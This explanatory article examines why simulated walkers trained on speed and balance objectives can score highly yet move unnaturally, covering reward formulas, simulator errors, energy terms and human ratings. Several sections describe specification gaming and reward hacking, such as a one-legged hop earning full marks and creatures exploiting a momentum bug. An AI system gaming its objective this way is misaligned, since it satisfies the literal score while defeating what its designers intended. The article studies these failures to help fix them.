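# Why simulated walkers that score well can look unnatural, and how human ratings correct them

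## Simulated walkers, the objectives that train them, and what natural movement means

A simulated walker is a computer model of a legged body in a virtual world with gravity and a floor, together with a program that moves its joints. Animators, roboticists and researchers in artificial evolution have worked on such walkers since at least the early 1990s. In the work described here, a search procedure finds the movement instead of a person writing it by hand. It tries many versions of the program, scores each on something measurable, such as the distance the body covers, and builds on those that score well. The resulting walkers can travel fast without falling and still look wrong. They may hop on one leg, flail their arms or drag a foot, because distance and speed don't measure whether people find a movement natural. One remedy is to have people rate short clips, or pick the better of two,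 and use their answers to guide the search.

### The simulator, the body and the controller

A physics simulator is a program that computes how objects move under forces. MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is a widely used simulator described in its *Overview*. Google DeepMind made it free in 2021. The simulator stores the state of the world as a list of numbers, mainly positions, angles and velocities. Each call to its main function advances that state by one time step, typically a few thousandths of a second. At each time step, it computes gravity, friction, the contact forces between the feet and the floor, and the forces at the joints. Ten seconds of walking take a few thousand time steps.

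The body is a tree of rigid segments, with each thigh attached to the torso, each shin to a thigh, and each foot to a shin. Each joint allows certain rotations. A knee is a hinge with a single angle, while a hip may turn about two or three axes. Joint torques, which are twisting forces about those axes, move the body in place of muscles.

The controller is the program that turns what the body senses into joint movements (people who work on reinforcement learning call it a policy). Some controllers output the torques themselves. Others output a target angle for each joint and leave the torque to a simulated spring. Reil and Husbands (2002), in *Evolution of Central Pattern Generators for Bipedal Walking*, took the spring approach for a pair of legs with no upper body and no feet. The torque at a joint follows

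$$\tau = k(\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta) - c\,\dot\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the current angle, $\dot\theta$ its rate of change, $k$ the stiffness of the spring and $c$ its damping. Reil and Husbands set $k$ and $c$ by hand, and remark that the values have a large effect on how realistic the movement is. So part of a walker's look is fixed before any search begins.

A gait is the repeating pattern of limb movements a body uses to travel. It arises from the interaction of the controller, the body and the floor, not from a sequence stored in the controller. A designer can therefore rarely predict it from the code.

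### Two ways to search for a controller

The two common search methods, evolution and reinforcement learning, both aim to increase a number, the objective. It is called the fitness function in evolution and the reward function in reinforcement learning.

The best-known use of evolution is Karl Sims's work of 1994 on virtual creatures built of rectangular blocks. Sims evolved the bodies along with the controllers. Each creature had a coded description listing its blocks, their sizes and joints, and a small network of sensors and arithmetic units that drove those joints. The cycle ran like this:

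1. The program generated a population of random descriptions, typically 300, and built a creature from each.
2. It ran each creature in the simulator for about ten seconds and gave it a score. For walking, the score was the speed of the creature's centre of mass, ignoring vertical motion.
3. The top fifth survived.
4. Offspring of the survivors filled the empty places, and the highest scorers had the most offspring. Of the new creatures, 40% were altered copies of one parent, 30% spliced two parents' descriptions together, and 30% had a part of one parent grafted onto the other.
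5. The cycle then repeated for 50 to 100 generations. A run of 100 took around three hours on a 32-processor machine.

Sims scored creatures on speed, but a tall creature can gain considerable speed by toppling over. He therefore let each land creature collapse first, without muscle power or friction, and began measuring only once its centre of mass stopped sinking. Errors in the simulated physics also produced undeserved speed. "Walking" in this work meant any travel over land, and the winners included creatures that hobbled, inched along like caterpillars, or rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air.

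The details of the cycle vary. In *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, Miconi and Channon replicated Sims's creatures with a smaller loop that draws three at random, ranks them by score, deletes the worst, and replaces it with either an offspring of the other two or an altered copy of the best. Reil and Husbands kept the body fixed and evolved only the numbers inside a network of ten artificial neurons, with 50 controllers per population and 120 generations per run. They measured fitness as the distance from the starting point and stopped a trial as soon as the centre of gravity sank below a set height. Ten of 100 runs produced a walker that stayed up for the full 50 seconds. In interactive evolution, a person rather than a formula chooses which candidates reproduce.

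Reinforcement learning usually works on one controller and adjusts it bit by bit. At every control step the controller receives the body's sensor readings and outputs an action, such as a set of torques. The simulator advances, and the reward function assigns a number to what just happened. This goes on until the trial runs out of time or the body falls. After a batch of trials the training algorithm changes the controller's internal weights, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely, and the next batch begins. The quantity it tries to raise is the expected total

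$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the controller, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Sims's loop needed one score for a whole trial, while a reinforcement learner gets one at each step. Both methods produce a series of candidates and tend to move towards those with higher reward, which is how *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes optimisation. For natural gait, this similarity matters more than the difference in scoring. Such a search may not reach the best possible controller, and the controllers it passes through on the way may not be sensible.

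### The standard bodies and what earns them points

Researchers compare methods on a few shared bodies that run in MuJoCo and come with Gymnasium, a free library of test tasks. *Hopper* is a flat figure with a single leg, confined to a vertical plane. *Walker2D* adds a second leg. *Half Cheetah* is also flat, with one front leg and one back leg. *Ant* moves in three dimensions on four legs, and *Humanoid* has legs, arms and a bending waist. Their objectives combine the same few terms: a bonus for each step on which the body stays up, a reward for forward speed in metres per second, and a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared torques. Ant and Humanoid also lose points for hard contact forces. The table gives the default settings. Its torque column shows the largest torque penalty possible in one step, when every joint is driven at full strength.

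| Body | Joint torques | Bonus per step for staying up | Points per m/s of forward speed | Largest torque penalty per step | Trial ends early if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.003 | height falls below 0.7 m or torso tilts past 0.2 radians |
| Walker2D | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.006 | height leaves 0.8–2.0 m or torso tilts past 1 radian |
| Half Cheetah | 6 | none | 1 | 0.6 | never |
| Ant | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 | torso height leaves 0.2–1.0 m |
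| Humanoid | 17 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.27 | torso height leaves 1.0–2.0 m |

The weights matter more than the list of terms. A Humanoid that stands still for a full trial of 1,000 steps, or 15 simulated seconds, collects about 5,000 points. Walking at one metre per second adds 1,250. Driving all seventeen joints at full torque throughout would lose at most 272 points, which walking 0.22 metres per second faster would offset. Ignoring the effort penalty therefore loses few points. No term depends on whether the two legs move alike, and the arms affect the score only through the torque they use and the contacts they make. Half Cheetah has no term for staying upright, so running on its back would not in itself lower its score.

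These numbers are conventions, and other people have picked different ones for the same body. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares three versions of the Humanoid running task. The per-step bonus for staying alive is 5 in the MuJoCo version and 2 in the other two, which also penalize electrical effort, joints pressed against their limits and foot contact. The DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of tasks, multiplies speed by factors for posture and effort instead of adding the terms. Two groups that report a high-scoring humanoid may therefore have rewarded rather different things.

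### Proxy objectives and specification gaming

Each of these formulas is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. Here, displacement, height and torque stand in for a walk. Specification gaming occurs when a search raises the proxy in a way the designer did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their cases, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. In another, a simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

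Krakovna and colleagues point out that whether such a result counts as a failure depends on the purpose. The flipped block is a good result for someone testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm found a way to raise its score. But it is useless to someone who needs stacked blocks, and in that case the specification is at fault.

Skalse and colleagues make the idea exact. Take two scores, the proxy $J_1$ and the true objective $J_2$. The pair is hackable if some two controllers $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exist for which

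$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Suppose a lopsided hop covers twelve metres, an even walk covers ten, and viewers prefer the walk. That one pair is enough to make distance hackable with respect to viewers' judgement. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the search may use any randomised controller, such a conflicting pair always exists, unless the two scores rank all controllers identically or one of them gives every controller the same value. The theorem does not establish whether a given search will encounter such a pair.

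*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more forgiving definition. It defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true objective under some reference behaviour, and reward hacking as raising the proxy in a way that produces something worse, by the true objective, than the reference behaviour. This fits walkers fairly well. Among ordinary walks, distance is a decent guide to quality, since a controller that stumbles doesn't get far, but it becomes less reliable when the search leaves that range. The definition also suggests a practical check, which is to have viewers compare the trained gait with the plain one the designer could have used instead. If they like the trained gait less, the training has done harm, whatever the score.

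### What "natural" means

People who write about walkers use "natural" in at least three senses: the gait resembles recorded human or animal motion, viewers accept it, or it is efficient for the walker's body. A gait can be natural in one sense but not another.

Closeness to recordings is the easiest kind of naturalness to compute. Motion capture records the joint movements of real people or animals, and the measure is some distance between those movements and the walker's. The result depends on which aspects of movement are compared. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) compared a humanoid robot with human subjects at 28 walking speeds. Hip and knee angles matched closely at most speeds, with correlations typically above 0.8. The turning forces and power at the joints matched less consistently, and the robot's left and right sides differed from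 each other more than a person's do.

Animators usually call movement "natural" when viewers accept it. *Real Time Animation of Virtual Humans*, by van Welbergen, van Basten and colleagues, treats the word as another term for looking realistic. Here, "natural" without qualification means that human viewers accept a movement as the way such a body would move. A hopping, flailing walker is unnatural in this sense. Movement can also closely resemble real motion without being accepted as real. Reil and Husbands note that earlier physics-based animations did so and could still fail when people had to tell them from footage of real movement. One likely reason is timing. *Predicting perceived naturalness of human animations based on generative movement primitive models* (2019) found that a movement's dynamics matter more to viewers than the poses in single frames, so a measure that compares poses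 one by one can miss what viewers react to. Viewers also judge more than the physics. NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company, reports a study from its own laboratories in which people's sense of naturalness differed between a simple object, such as a bouncing ball, and a human body in motion.

Viewers can also judge the movement of bodies that nobody can motion-capture, such as a one-legged Hopper or a creature made of blocks. Miconi and Channon credit Sims's creatures with a "nature-like aspect" that they find missing from some later ones, and they could hardly have meant closeness to recorded motion.

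How efficiently a walker moves depends on its body and motors. Efficiency is usually measured by the cost of transport, the energy used per unit of body weight and distance travelled. A robot whose mass and motors differ from a person's muscles and bones need not be most efficient when it moves like a person. *GaitSpan* (2026) describes a humanoid controller trained on human demonstrations that had human-like posture and expressive limb coordination, but used more energy at most of the tested speeds than a controller that developed its gaits from the robot's own walking skill. The first controller's pattern of movement also changed only modestly as the commanded speed rose.

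## Why a gait can earn full marks and still look wrong

A high-scoring gait can look wrong for several reasons. The objective may give a hop and a walk the same score. A limb may affect the score so little that its movement is mostly accidental. The search may get stuck on an early gait. A term added to the objective to improve the gait may distort it instead. An error in the simulator may let the body travel in a way no real body could. Fixing one of these problems rarely does much for another, so it helps to know which one is the cause.

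### Different gaits, same score

The DeepMind Control Suite includes a walking task for a flat, two-legged body called Walker. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, describe its reward in words, as a combination of an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) gives it as a formula:

$$r = \frac{3S + U}{4} \times M.$$

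Here $S$ depends on the height of the torso, $U$ on how upright it is, and $M$ on forward speed. DeepMind's code defines them as

$$S = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \ge 1.2 \\ 0.1^{((1.2-h)/0.6)^2} & \text{if } h < 1.2 \end{cases} \qquad U = \frac{1+\cos\varphi}{2} \qquad M = \frac{1+5\min(v,1)}{6},$$

where $h$ is the torso's height in metres, $\varphi$ its lean from the vertical, and $v$ its forward speed in metres per second (backward movement counts as zero). None of the three can exceed 1, so a trial of 1,000 steps can earn at most 1,000 points.

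Tassa and colleagues designed $S$ to stop rising at a height of 1.2 metres and $M$ at a speed of one metre per second. Most of their rewards use a function called `tolerance`, which returns 1 anywhere inside a chosen range and can fall off smoothly outside it. This puts nearly every task in the suite on the same scale from 0 to 1,000, so readers can easily tell whether a method has solved a task. But because the rewards stop rising, the score cannot rank solutions that earn full marks.

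The gaits in this table are invented, to show the arithmetic:

| Gait | Torso height | Lean | Forward speed | Points in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even walk on two legs | 1.25 m | 0° | 1.1 m/s | 1,000 |
| Hop on one leg, other leg trailing | 1.22 to 1.40 m | 0° | 1.1 m/s | 1,000 |
| The same hop, leaning | 1.22 to 1.40 m | 10° | 1.1 m/s | 998 |
| Even walk on two legs, slower | 1.25 m | 0° | 0.8 m/s | 833 |
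| Standing still | 1.25 m | 0° | 0 m/s | 167 |

The hop gets full marks because the formula has no term for legs, so the score doesn't depend on how many touch the floor or in what order. Most viewers would presumably prefer the slower walk to either hop, yet it scores 165 points less than the leaning hop. A real gait would lose a little more. For example, if the torso dips six centimetres below the 1.2-metre line for a fifth of the trial, the loss is about 3 points, far less than the penalty for walking slowly.

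In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained the Walker on the suite's own reward, and the resulting controller reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. When they used 200 human comparisons instead of that reward, the Walker walked on both legs. Their evidence for the one-legged gait is five frames from one controller, so it shows that the reward permits such a gait but not how often training produces one.

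The objectives for other bodies in the suite have the same gap. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) lists two components in the walking reward for the four-legged Quadruped: the uprightness of its torso and its forward speed. A quadruped that dragged a hind leg could still earn the full reward. Tassa and colleagues note that many styles of movement solve the suite's humanoid task, such as running backwards or sideways. They consider this an advantage because it lets a search explore several solutions, but it is a problem for someone who wants a natural run.

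A score that keeps rising with speed produces fewer ties, but the resulting gaits can still look unnatural. The suite's Cheetah earns a tenth of a point per step for each metre per second, up to ten metres per second. Below that limit, the faster of two gaits scores higher, however it looks. If a lopsided gallop is slightly faster than an even one, this score favours the lopsided gallop, whereas the Walker's formula would have left the choice to chance.

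### Limbs that hardly affect the score

The Walker has no arms. Humanoids do, and they seldom need them to cover ground. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) describes a flat walker, a four-legged body and a humanoid that learned to cross obstacle courses. At each step the humanoid's reward was

$$r = \min(v_x, v_{\max}) - 0.005\,(v_x^2 + v_y^2) - 0.05\,y^2 - 0.02\,\lVert u\rVert^2 + 0.02,$$

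where $v_x$ is forward speed, $v_y$ sideways speed, $y$ sideways drift, and $u$ the list of signals to the motors. The cap $v_{\max}$ was usually 4 metres per second.

The objective penalizes arm movement only slightly. The arms have no term of their own and appear only in $u$, along with every other motor. Suppose that six motors drive the arms and that a signal of 1 means full strength. Thrashing both arms as hard as possible then subtracts $6 \times 0.02 = 0.12$ points per step, while running at 3 metres per second adds about 2.96. Running an eighth of a metre per second faster would offset the thrashing.

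Gentler movement is barely penalized, because the penalty grows with the square of the signal. At a tenth of full strength, the six arm motors together reduce the reward by 0.0012 points per step. The normal rise and fall of the humanoid's speed within each stride changes the reward by far more, so the training algorithm gets very little information about whether the arms should be still. The arms may well keep doing whatever they were doing when the legs learned to run. A viewer would see an arm frozen in an odd position or waving out of time with the legs.

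Some flailing does have a use, though. In 1994 Jeffrey Ventrella evolved jointed stick figures for locomotion, with extra fitness terms for what they did with their heads. Where those terms were weak or absent, some populations swung their heads wildly to shift the centre of mass, and others used the head as an extra foot. A viewer would find both unnatural, but it is hard to tell from a video whether a head movement helps the gait. Locking the joint and running the controller again would show whether it does. If the score barely changes, the movement was idle, and a slightly higher penalty for effort may be enough to remove it. If the body falls, the gait depends on the movement, and the search has to find a different way to balance.

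### Searches that settle on an early gait

A search improves a controller through small changes, so to get from one gait to another it has to pass through the gaits in between, which may be worse than either.

To turn its hop into a walk, the Walker that hops for 1,000 points would have to bring its trailing leg forward and put weight on it, and its first attempts would probably trip it up. If those attempts score 700, the training algorithm makes them less likely, and the hop stays. More computing time doesn't help much, since the hop already has the maximum score. A search can also get stuck below the maximum in the same way. A limp that scores 900 will persist if every small change to it lowers the score. Such a gait is a local optimum, meaning that it scores higher than similar gaits but is not the best possible.

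*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The simulated robot had six seconds to reach a target one to five metres away and was rewarded for its position only during the last second, so the controller could choose its own path and gait. In every training run, the robot learned to walk in only one direction relative to its body, and it turned to go elsewhere instead of stepping sideways or backwards. That direction differed at random between runs. Rudin and colleagues suspect a "very attractive local minimum", which is the optimum described above, because they treat training as minimising a cost function.

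That randomness suggests that the objective didn't favour any particular direction, since otherwise the runs should have converged on the same one. Each run seems to have kept the direction in which it first made progress. Ventrella's populations varied similarly. Many evolved limbs that moved alternately, but quite often a population converged on swinging all its limbs in unison, which produced hopping and inching.

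Repeating the training from several random starting points can help explain an ugly gait. If the runs end in different gaits with about the same score, the objective doesn't distinguish between them, and a longer search won't change that. If the ugly gaits also score lower, the search got stuck, and a broader one might escape. The check can be quick. Rudin and colleagues trained with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, and a run took about an hour.

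### Terms that push the gait out of shape

In the cases so far, the objective left too much out. An objective can also include something that makes the gait look wrong to viewers, often because someone added it to make the robot easier to control or train.

Engineers usually train a legged robot by commanding a velocity and rewarding the controller for matching it. This is convenient because a path planner or a person with a joystick can then steer the robot by sending velocities. But walking animals don't normally keep their bodies at constant velocity, and Rudin and colleagues point out that doing so takes extra effort. A four-legged robot comes closest to constant velocity when it trots, moving diagonally opposite legs together, and most earlier learned controllers produced a trot. Small steps also disturb the body less than large ones, so the controller takes many small steps. To lengthen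 them, engineers then add a reward for keeping the feet in the air or lifting them clear of the ground.

Rudin and colleagues compared velocity tracking with two objectives based on position. One rewarded closeness to the target at every moment, and the other rewarded it only in the final second. All three objectives had the same penalties for effort, collisions and abrupt movement.

| What the objective rewards | Resulting gait | What it looks like |
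|---|---|---|
| Matching a commanded velocity at every moment | Trot | Steady body, many small steps |
| Being close to the target at every moment | Three-phase gait, towards the right hind side | Fast and aggressive |
| Being close to the target in the last second | Three-phase gait, towards the front left | Larger, smoother steps and more movement of the body |

In the three-phase gaits, one leg lands first, then two together, then the last. Rudin and colleagues write that people generally perceive the motion under the last objective as more natural than the trot. They base this on their impression of video and did not test it with viewers, so it is weaker evidence than their measurements. They measured effort as squared torque per distance travelled. The velocity-tracking controller used more effort than the others at low speed, but all three used about the same at high speed. The natural-looking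 gait was unfamiliar, as it was asymmetric and carried the robot diagonally. They did not run the aggressive controller on the real robot for fear of damage.

The objective that Rudin and colleagues preferred also caused a distortion. The robot was penalized for the effort of walking, and its reward for arriving came at a fixed time however it got there. Their training algorithm is stable only with a discount $\gamma$ below 1, which makes a late penalty count for less than an early one, so the controller scored higher by postponing the effort. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 50 control steps per second (figures chosen for illustration), a penalty that comes three seconds later counts for only 22% as much. The robot learned to stand and wait, then dash to the target at the last moment. The researchers stopped this by penalizing speeds below 0.1 metres per second when the robot was more than half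 a metre from the target.

Ventrella's 1994 figures show the same problem with posture. When he rewarded them for holding their heads high, they evolved more upright postures, and some looked roughly human, except for a large tail like a kangaroo's. They had no senses and couldn't correct their balance, so sustained walking on two legs was nearly impossible. They ambled along awkwardly, using the tail as a third leg. Another population given the same reward evolved into a sort of six-legged horse that moved sideways. He also had to adjust the weights several times. When he penalized head movement heavily, the figures evolved not to move at all, because any locomotion moves the head a little.

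In a more recent case, *Eureka* (2023) used a language model to write the reward function as code and revise it after each round of training. In one session, a person wanted a simulated humanoid to run. The model wrote a reward for forward speed, alternating leg movements and an upright torso, with a penalty whenever both feet were off the ground. The person reported that the result "looks like duck walk". The model then raised the reward for an upright torso and added one for height. But the penalty for having both feet in the air may also have been at fault, because running, unlike walking, lifts both feet off the ground in every stride. Rewarding speed while penalising flight favours quick steps with one foot always on the floor, and a low, waddling gait is one way to take them.

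Each of these terms sounds sensible on its own, so a designer who checks the list before training would probably approve it. Removing one suspect term and retraining is a more reliable test than reading the formula.

### Errors in the simulated physics

Some high-scoring movement is impossible outside the simulator. In certain runs, Sims's block creatures grew appendages like paddles and travelled by hitting themselves with them. In the real world this cannot work. When one part of a body strikes another, the two parts push on each other with equal and opposite forces, and these cancel in the total:

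$$\frac{d\mathbf{P}}{dt} = \sum \mathbf{F}_{\text{external}},$$

where $\mathbf{P}$ is the momentum of the whole body. Only something outside the body, such as the floor or the surrounding water, can change it. Sims's simulator had a bug in its handling of momentum, so a blow to the creature's own body left a net push. Evolution selected the creatures that hit themselves most effectively.

A simulator can also create energy without any bug of that kind, simply because it advances time in steps. Picture a foot on a springy floor that bounces about eight times a second, which corresponds to an angular frequency $\omega$ of 50 radians per second. Under the simplest update rule, which computes the new position and speed from the old ones, each step of length $h$ multiplies the energy of the bounce by

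$$1 + \omega^2 h^2.$$

With steps of 0.002 seconds, each step multiplies the foot's energy by 1.01. After 100 steps, or a fifth of a second, the foot has 2.7 times its initial energy. A controller that learned to tap the floor in the right way would get a push from this added energy. Halving the time step reduces the gain over the same period to a factor of about 1.65. Most bodies in the Control Suite are simulated with a better rule that doesn't steadily add energy. Tassa and colleagues still warn that simulated physics can become unstable, mostly because of the time steps, and that learning agents are good at finding and exploiting the instabilities.

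Simulators can also model motors inaccurately, which matters to people who build real robots. Rudin and colleagues simulated ANYmal's motors with a neural network trained on their behaviour. At very high speeds, the network still allowed large torques that the real motors cannot deliver, so a controller could have learned jumps the robot couldn't perform. The researchers therefore limited each torque according to the motor's speed.

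A gait that exploits a simulation error is often easy to spot on screen. The body glides while nothing pushes against the ground, or a limb vibrates too fast to follow. Other cases are less clear. In Krakovna and colleagues' collection, one robot hooked its legs together and slid along, which might have depended on an error in the contact forces or just on a slippery floor. Running the same controller with a shorter time step, or in a second simulator, helps to distinguish the two. If the robot loses most of its speed, the movement probably depended on an error in the first simulation. The test isn't perfect, because a gait that exploits no error can also fail if it is sensitive to small changes in the physics.

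### Whether both are specification gaming

People commonly group the one-legged hop with the self-hitting creature, and both fit Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming, but they differ in a way that matters for fixing them. The hop is a legitimate way to travel. A real machine could do it, and the simulator computed it correctly, but the objective didn't specify that the designer wanted something else. The self-hitting creature's movement is possible only because the simulator got the physics wrong, so "exploit" is the better word for it.

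Lee and colleagues call the one-legged Walker "reward exploitation", and explain that an agent can exploit unexpected sources of reward. That describes the paddles better than the hop. The hop earned points for height, uprightness and speed, which the designers meant to reward, and it scored no higher than a good walk would have.

The same difference appears in the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which an objective is hackable if the proxy and the true objective rank two controllers in opposite orders. The leaning hop and the slower walk make the Walker's objective hackable if viewers prefer the walk, because the hop scores 998 points and the walk 833. The upright hop and the brisk walk in the table don't meet the definition, because they tie at 1,000 points and the proxy doesn't rank them. A search that ends in the upright hop instead of the brisk walk has therefore picked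 the worse of two gaits with equal scores, without raising the proxy at the expense of the true objective.

The development of the Control Suite also suggests that exploitable physics and rewards that ignore gait need separate treatment. Tassa and colleagues ran a variety of learning agents against every task and revised the designs until the physics seemed stable and impossible to exploit, and until at least one agent solved each task correctly. Three years later, Lee and colleagues' Walker got full marks while moving on one leg. Testing for exploits could not have prevented this, because nothing was wrong with the physics, and requiring one agent to solve each task correctly left others free to solve it differently.

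There are two fair objections to this distinction. The first is that a viewer sees an unacceptable walk in either case, which is a reason to keep the broad term for the outcome. The second is that some cases fall in between. Sims also staged contests in which two creatures competed for a cube, and some evolved to be very tall and won by falling on it. The physics of the fall was right, but the contest rules had a loophole, which Sims closed by making taller creatures start further back. Rudin and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded the robot's position only very briefly at the end of a trial. It learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. The simulated forces were again correct, but the trial ended before the crash, whereas a real robot would have hit the ground. Lengthening the rewarded period to a full second forced the robot to stop at the target and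 stay standing.

If an unnatural gait would no longer earn its score with accurate physics and a longer trial, the simulator or the trial needs repair, and nobody needs to judge the gait's style. Otherwise, better physics won't help, and the designer has to add what the objective left out or remove the term that distorts the gait.

### What remains on real humanoids

Running a controller on a physical robot automatically rules out some unnatural gaits. If the controller relies on errors in the simulated physics, the robot falls over or stands still. But unwanted gaits that are physically possible can still work on the robot.

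Designers of real humanoids therefore no longer train on speed and balance alone. The walking objective in *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024), which presents a two-legged research robot, has four parts. The first rewards matching the commanded velocity. The second penalizes bobbing, rolling and pitching of the body, large torques, and abrupt changes of action. The third keeps the hips and knees near a normal posture and the body upright. The fourth contains gait-quality terms, which the designers call necessary for "reasonable walking gaits". These terms reward keeping the feet in the air longer and discourage slipping and hard landings. Rudin and colleagues had traced the need for the same air-time correction in four-legged robots to velocity tracking.

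In *NAVIGAIT*, Janwani, Madabushi and Tucker (2025) write that simple objectives such as "go forward" tend to produce walking that may be neither safe nor pleasant to look at, and that designing a better reward is slow and unintuitive. Their controller for BRUCE, a low-cost humanoid, learns only how to choose gaits from a precomputed library and correct them. They trained two controllers with the same structure that walk in visibly different styles, with the difference in style coming from the library. For a modern humanoid, as for the flat Walker, a target velocity doesn't determine how the walk should look.

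Viewers of such machines might object to something subtler than a hop, possibly the unevenness between left and right that the 2026 biomechanical comparison found in a humanoid robot. An objective with no term that compares the two legs would allow this unevenness. A small mechanical difference between the legs could also cause it, and gait measurements alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

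## Adding physical and biological terms to the objective

The humanoid could thrash its arms with almost no penalty for effort, and the Walker that hopped on one leg had no such penalty. An obvious remedy is to constrain movement much as nature does. The designer adds terms for energy use, left-right symmetry, or the limits of muscle to the objective, then runs the search to find a gait. This requires no human raters or recordings, so it also works for bodies that nobody could record, such as a six-legged creature that exists only in a simulator.

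### Why accurate physics might be enough

Moving uses a significant share of an animal's energy, so evolution should have favoured animals that use less energy to travel. If it did, the familiar gaits are the ones that use the least energy for each body and speed, and a search that minimises energy in an accurate simulator should find them without anyone describing a gait. Horses fit this account. Walking, trotting and galloping each use the least energy over a different range of speeds, which Hoyt and Taylor used in 1981 to explain why horses change gait as they speed up.

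Very simple models also need more than an energy term. Rebula and Kuo (2015), in *The Cost of Leg Forces in Bipedal Locomotion*, note that minimising the mechanical work of two model legs is enough to produce both walking and running. But the model legs push on the ground with far higher and sharper peaks of force than a person's legs do. The forces became human-like only when the objective penalised rapid changes in force as well as work.

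Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) hypothesise in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion* that natural locomotion in whole simulated bodies will emerge from simple principles of biomechanics, without motion examples or knowledge of the particular body. Many people who predict human movement by simulation start from a similar idea. *A PRISMA systematic review through time on predictive musculoskeletal simulations* reports that 73% of the papers using optimisation try to reduce the model's effort or energy.

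### Energy at the joints

"Effort" can mean several quantities, and the choice affects the gait. The simplest is the size of the joint torques, $\lVert\tau\rVert$, or its square. Another is mechanical power, which is torque times joint velocity, summed over the joints:

$$P = \sum_i \tau_i\,\dot\theta_i.$$

Holding a deep crouch requires large knee torques but no joint movement, so a torque penalty discourages it, while a penalty on power, the product of torque and joint velocity, does not. When a motor slows a joint down, torque and velocity have opposite signs, so their product is negative. Simply adding the products across joints would then lower the penalty as if the body had recovered energy, which muscles cannot do. Taking the absolute value of each product before adding them prevents this.

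The best evidence for the energy argument comes from a four-legged robot. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained controllers for the A1, a machine of about 12 kilograms with twelve motors, using the reward

$$r = 20\,v^* - 20\,\lvert v_x - v^*\rvert - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - 0.04\,P,$$

where $v^*$ is the target speed, $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the forward and sideways speeds, and $\omega$ is the rate of turning. The term $20\,v^*$ is a bonus for staying up. Nothing in the formula mentions feet. With the same weights throughout, three target speeds produced three gaits. The table compares their energy use in simulation with that of a conventional controller that has the footfall order programmed in.

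| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, programmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk, feet landing one after another | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot, diagonal legs landing together | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, all four feet landing almost together | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The programmed controller's figures are higher partly because it doesn't try to save energy when it swings a leg forward. Removing the energy term was a cleaner test. Every controller trained without it tapped its feet rapidly, and one fell off the terrain after four seconds. The three gaits trained with the energy term kept the same footfall order on the real robot.

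Fu and colleagues also compared the robot with animals by the Froude number, $F = v^2/gh$, where $v$ is speed, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $h$ is hip height. Animals of different sizes tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The robot's three values were 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110, close to the 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 at which sheep change gait. The researchers chose the target speeds, and therefore these values, so the more interesting result is that the robot walked where sheep walk and trotted where they trot. The match was weaker at the top speed, where sheep canter or gallop but the robot galloped for a few seconds and then settled into its bounce.

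These gaits depended on the terrain and the training method as well as the energy term. Fu and colleagues trained on slightly uneven ground, which makes the robot lift its feet higher than the reward requires. When they used flat ground with the same reward, all ten runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits. When they trained one controller for the whole range of speeds, it learned only the walk and the trot. It trotted at high speed although the bounce would have used less energy, so the search may miss an energy-saving gait that exists. One controller learned all three gaits after first imitating the three specialist controllers.

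### How much energy should weigh

The weight on the energy term can be too low or too high. The following example uses Fu and colleagues' reward with a target of 0.9 metres per second and leaves out the sideways and turning terms. Its speeds and powers are invented.

| Behaviour | Speed | Power | Points per step, weight 0 | Weight 0.04 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 m/s | 0 W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
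| First clumsy shuffle | 0.10 m/s | 200 W | 2 | −6 | −98 |
| Trot with tapping feet | 0.89 m/s | 100 W | 17.8 | 13.8 | −32.2 |
| Smooth trot | 0.85 m/s | 40 W | 17 | 15.4 | −3 |

With no energy term, the tapping trot scores highest because it holds the target speed slightly better than the smooth trot. With an energy weight of 0.04, the smooth trot scores highest. At a weight of 0.5, all movement scores below zero, so the robot does best by standing still.

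The clumsy shuffle matters because every controller starts out clumsy. At a weight of 0.04, its first steps score −6, so training pushes it back towards standing. Those steps score higher than standing only if the weight is below 0.01, but the smooth trot scores higher than the tapping one only if the weight is above about 0.013. In this example, no fixed weight both encourages the first steps and selects the better gait. Real training is noisier than the table and can sometimes get past this problem. Fu and colleagues' robot learned to stand still early in training, then began to move with the weight unchanged.

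Yu and colleagues penalized the size of the torques, using an energy weight of 0.4 for their two-legged walker. Standard training at that weight typically produced a controller that stood still or fell over slowly. At a weight of 0.1, the body walked, but jerkily, and used about three times as much torque as their final controller.

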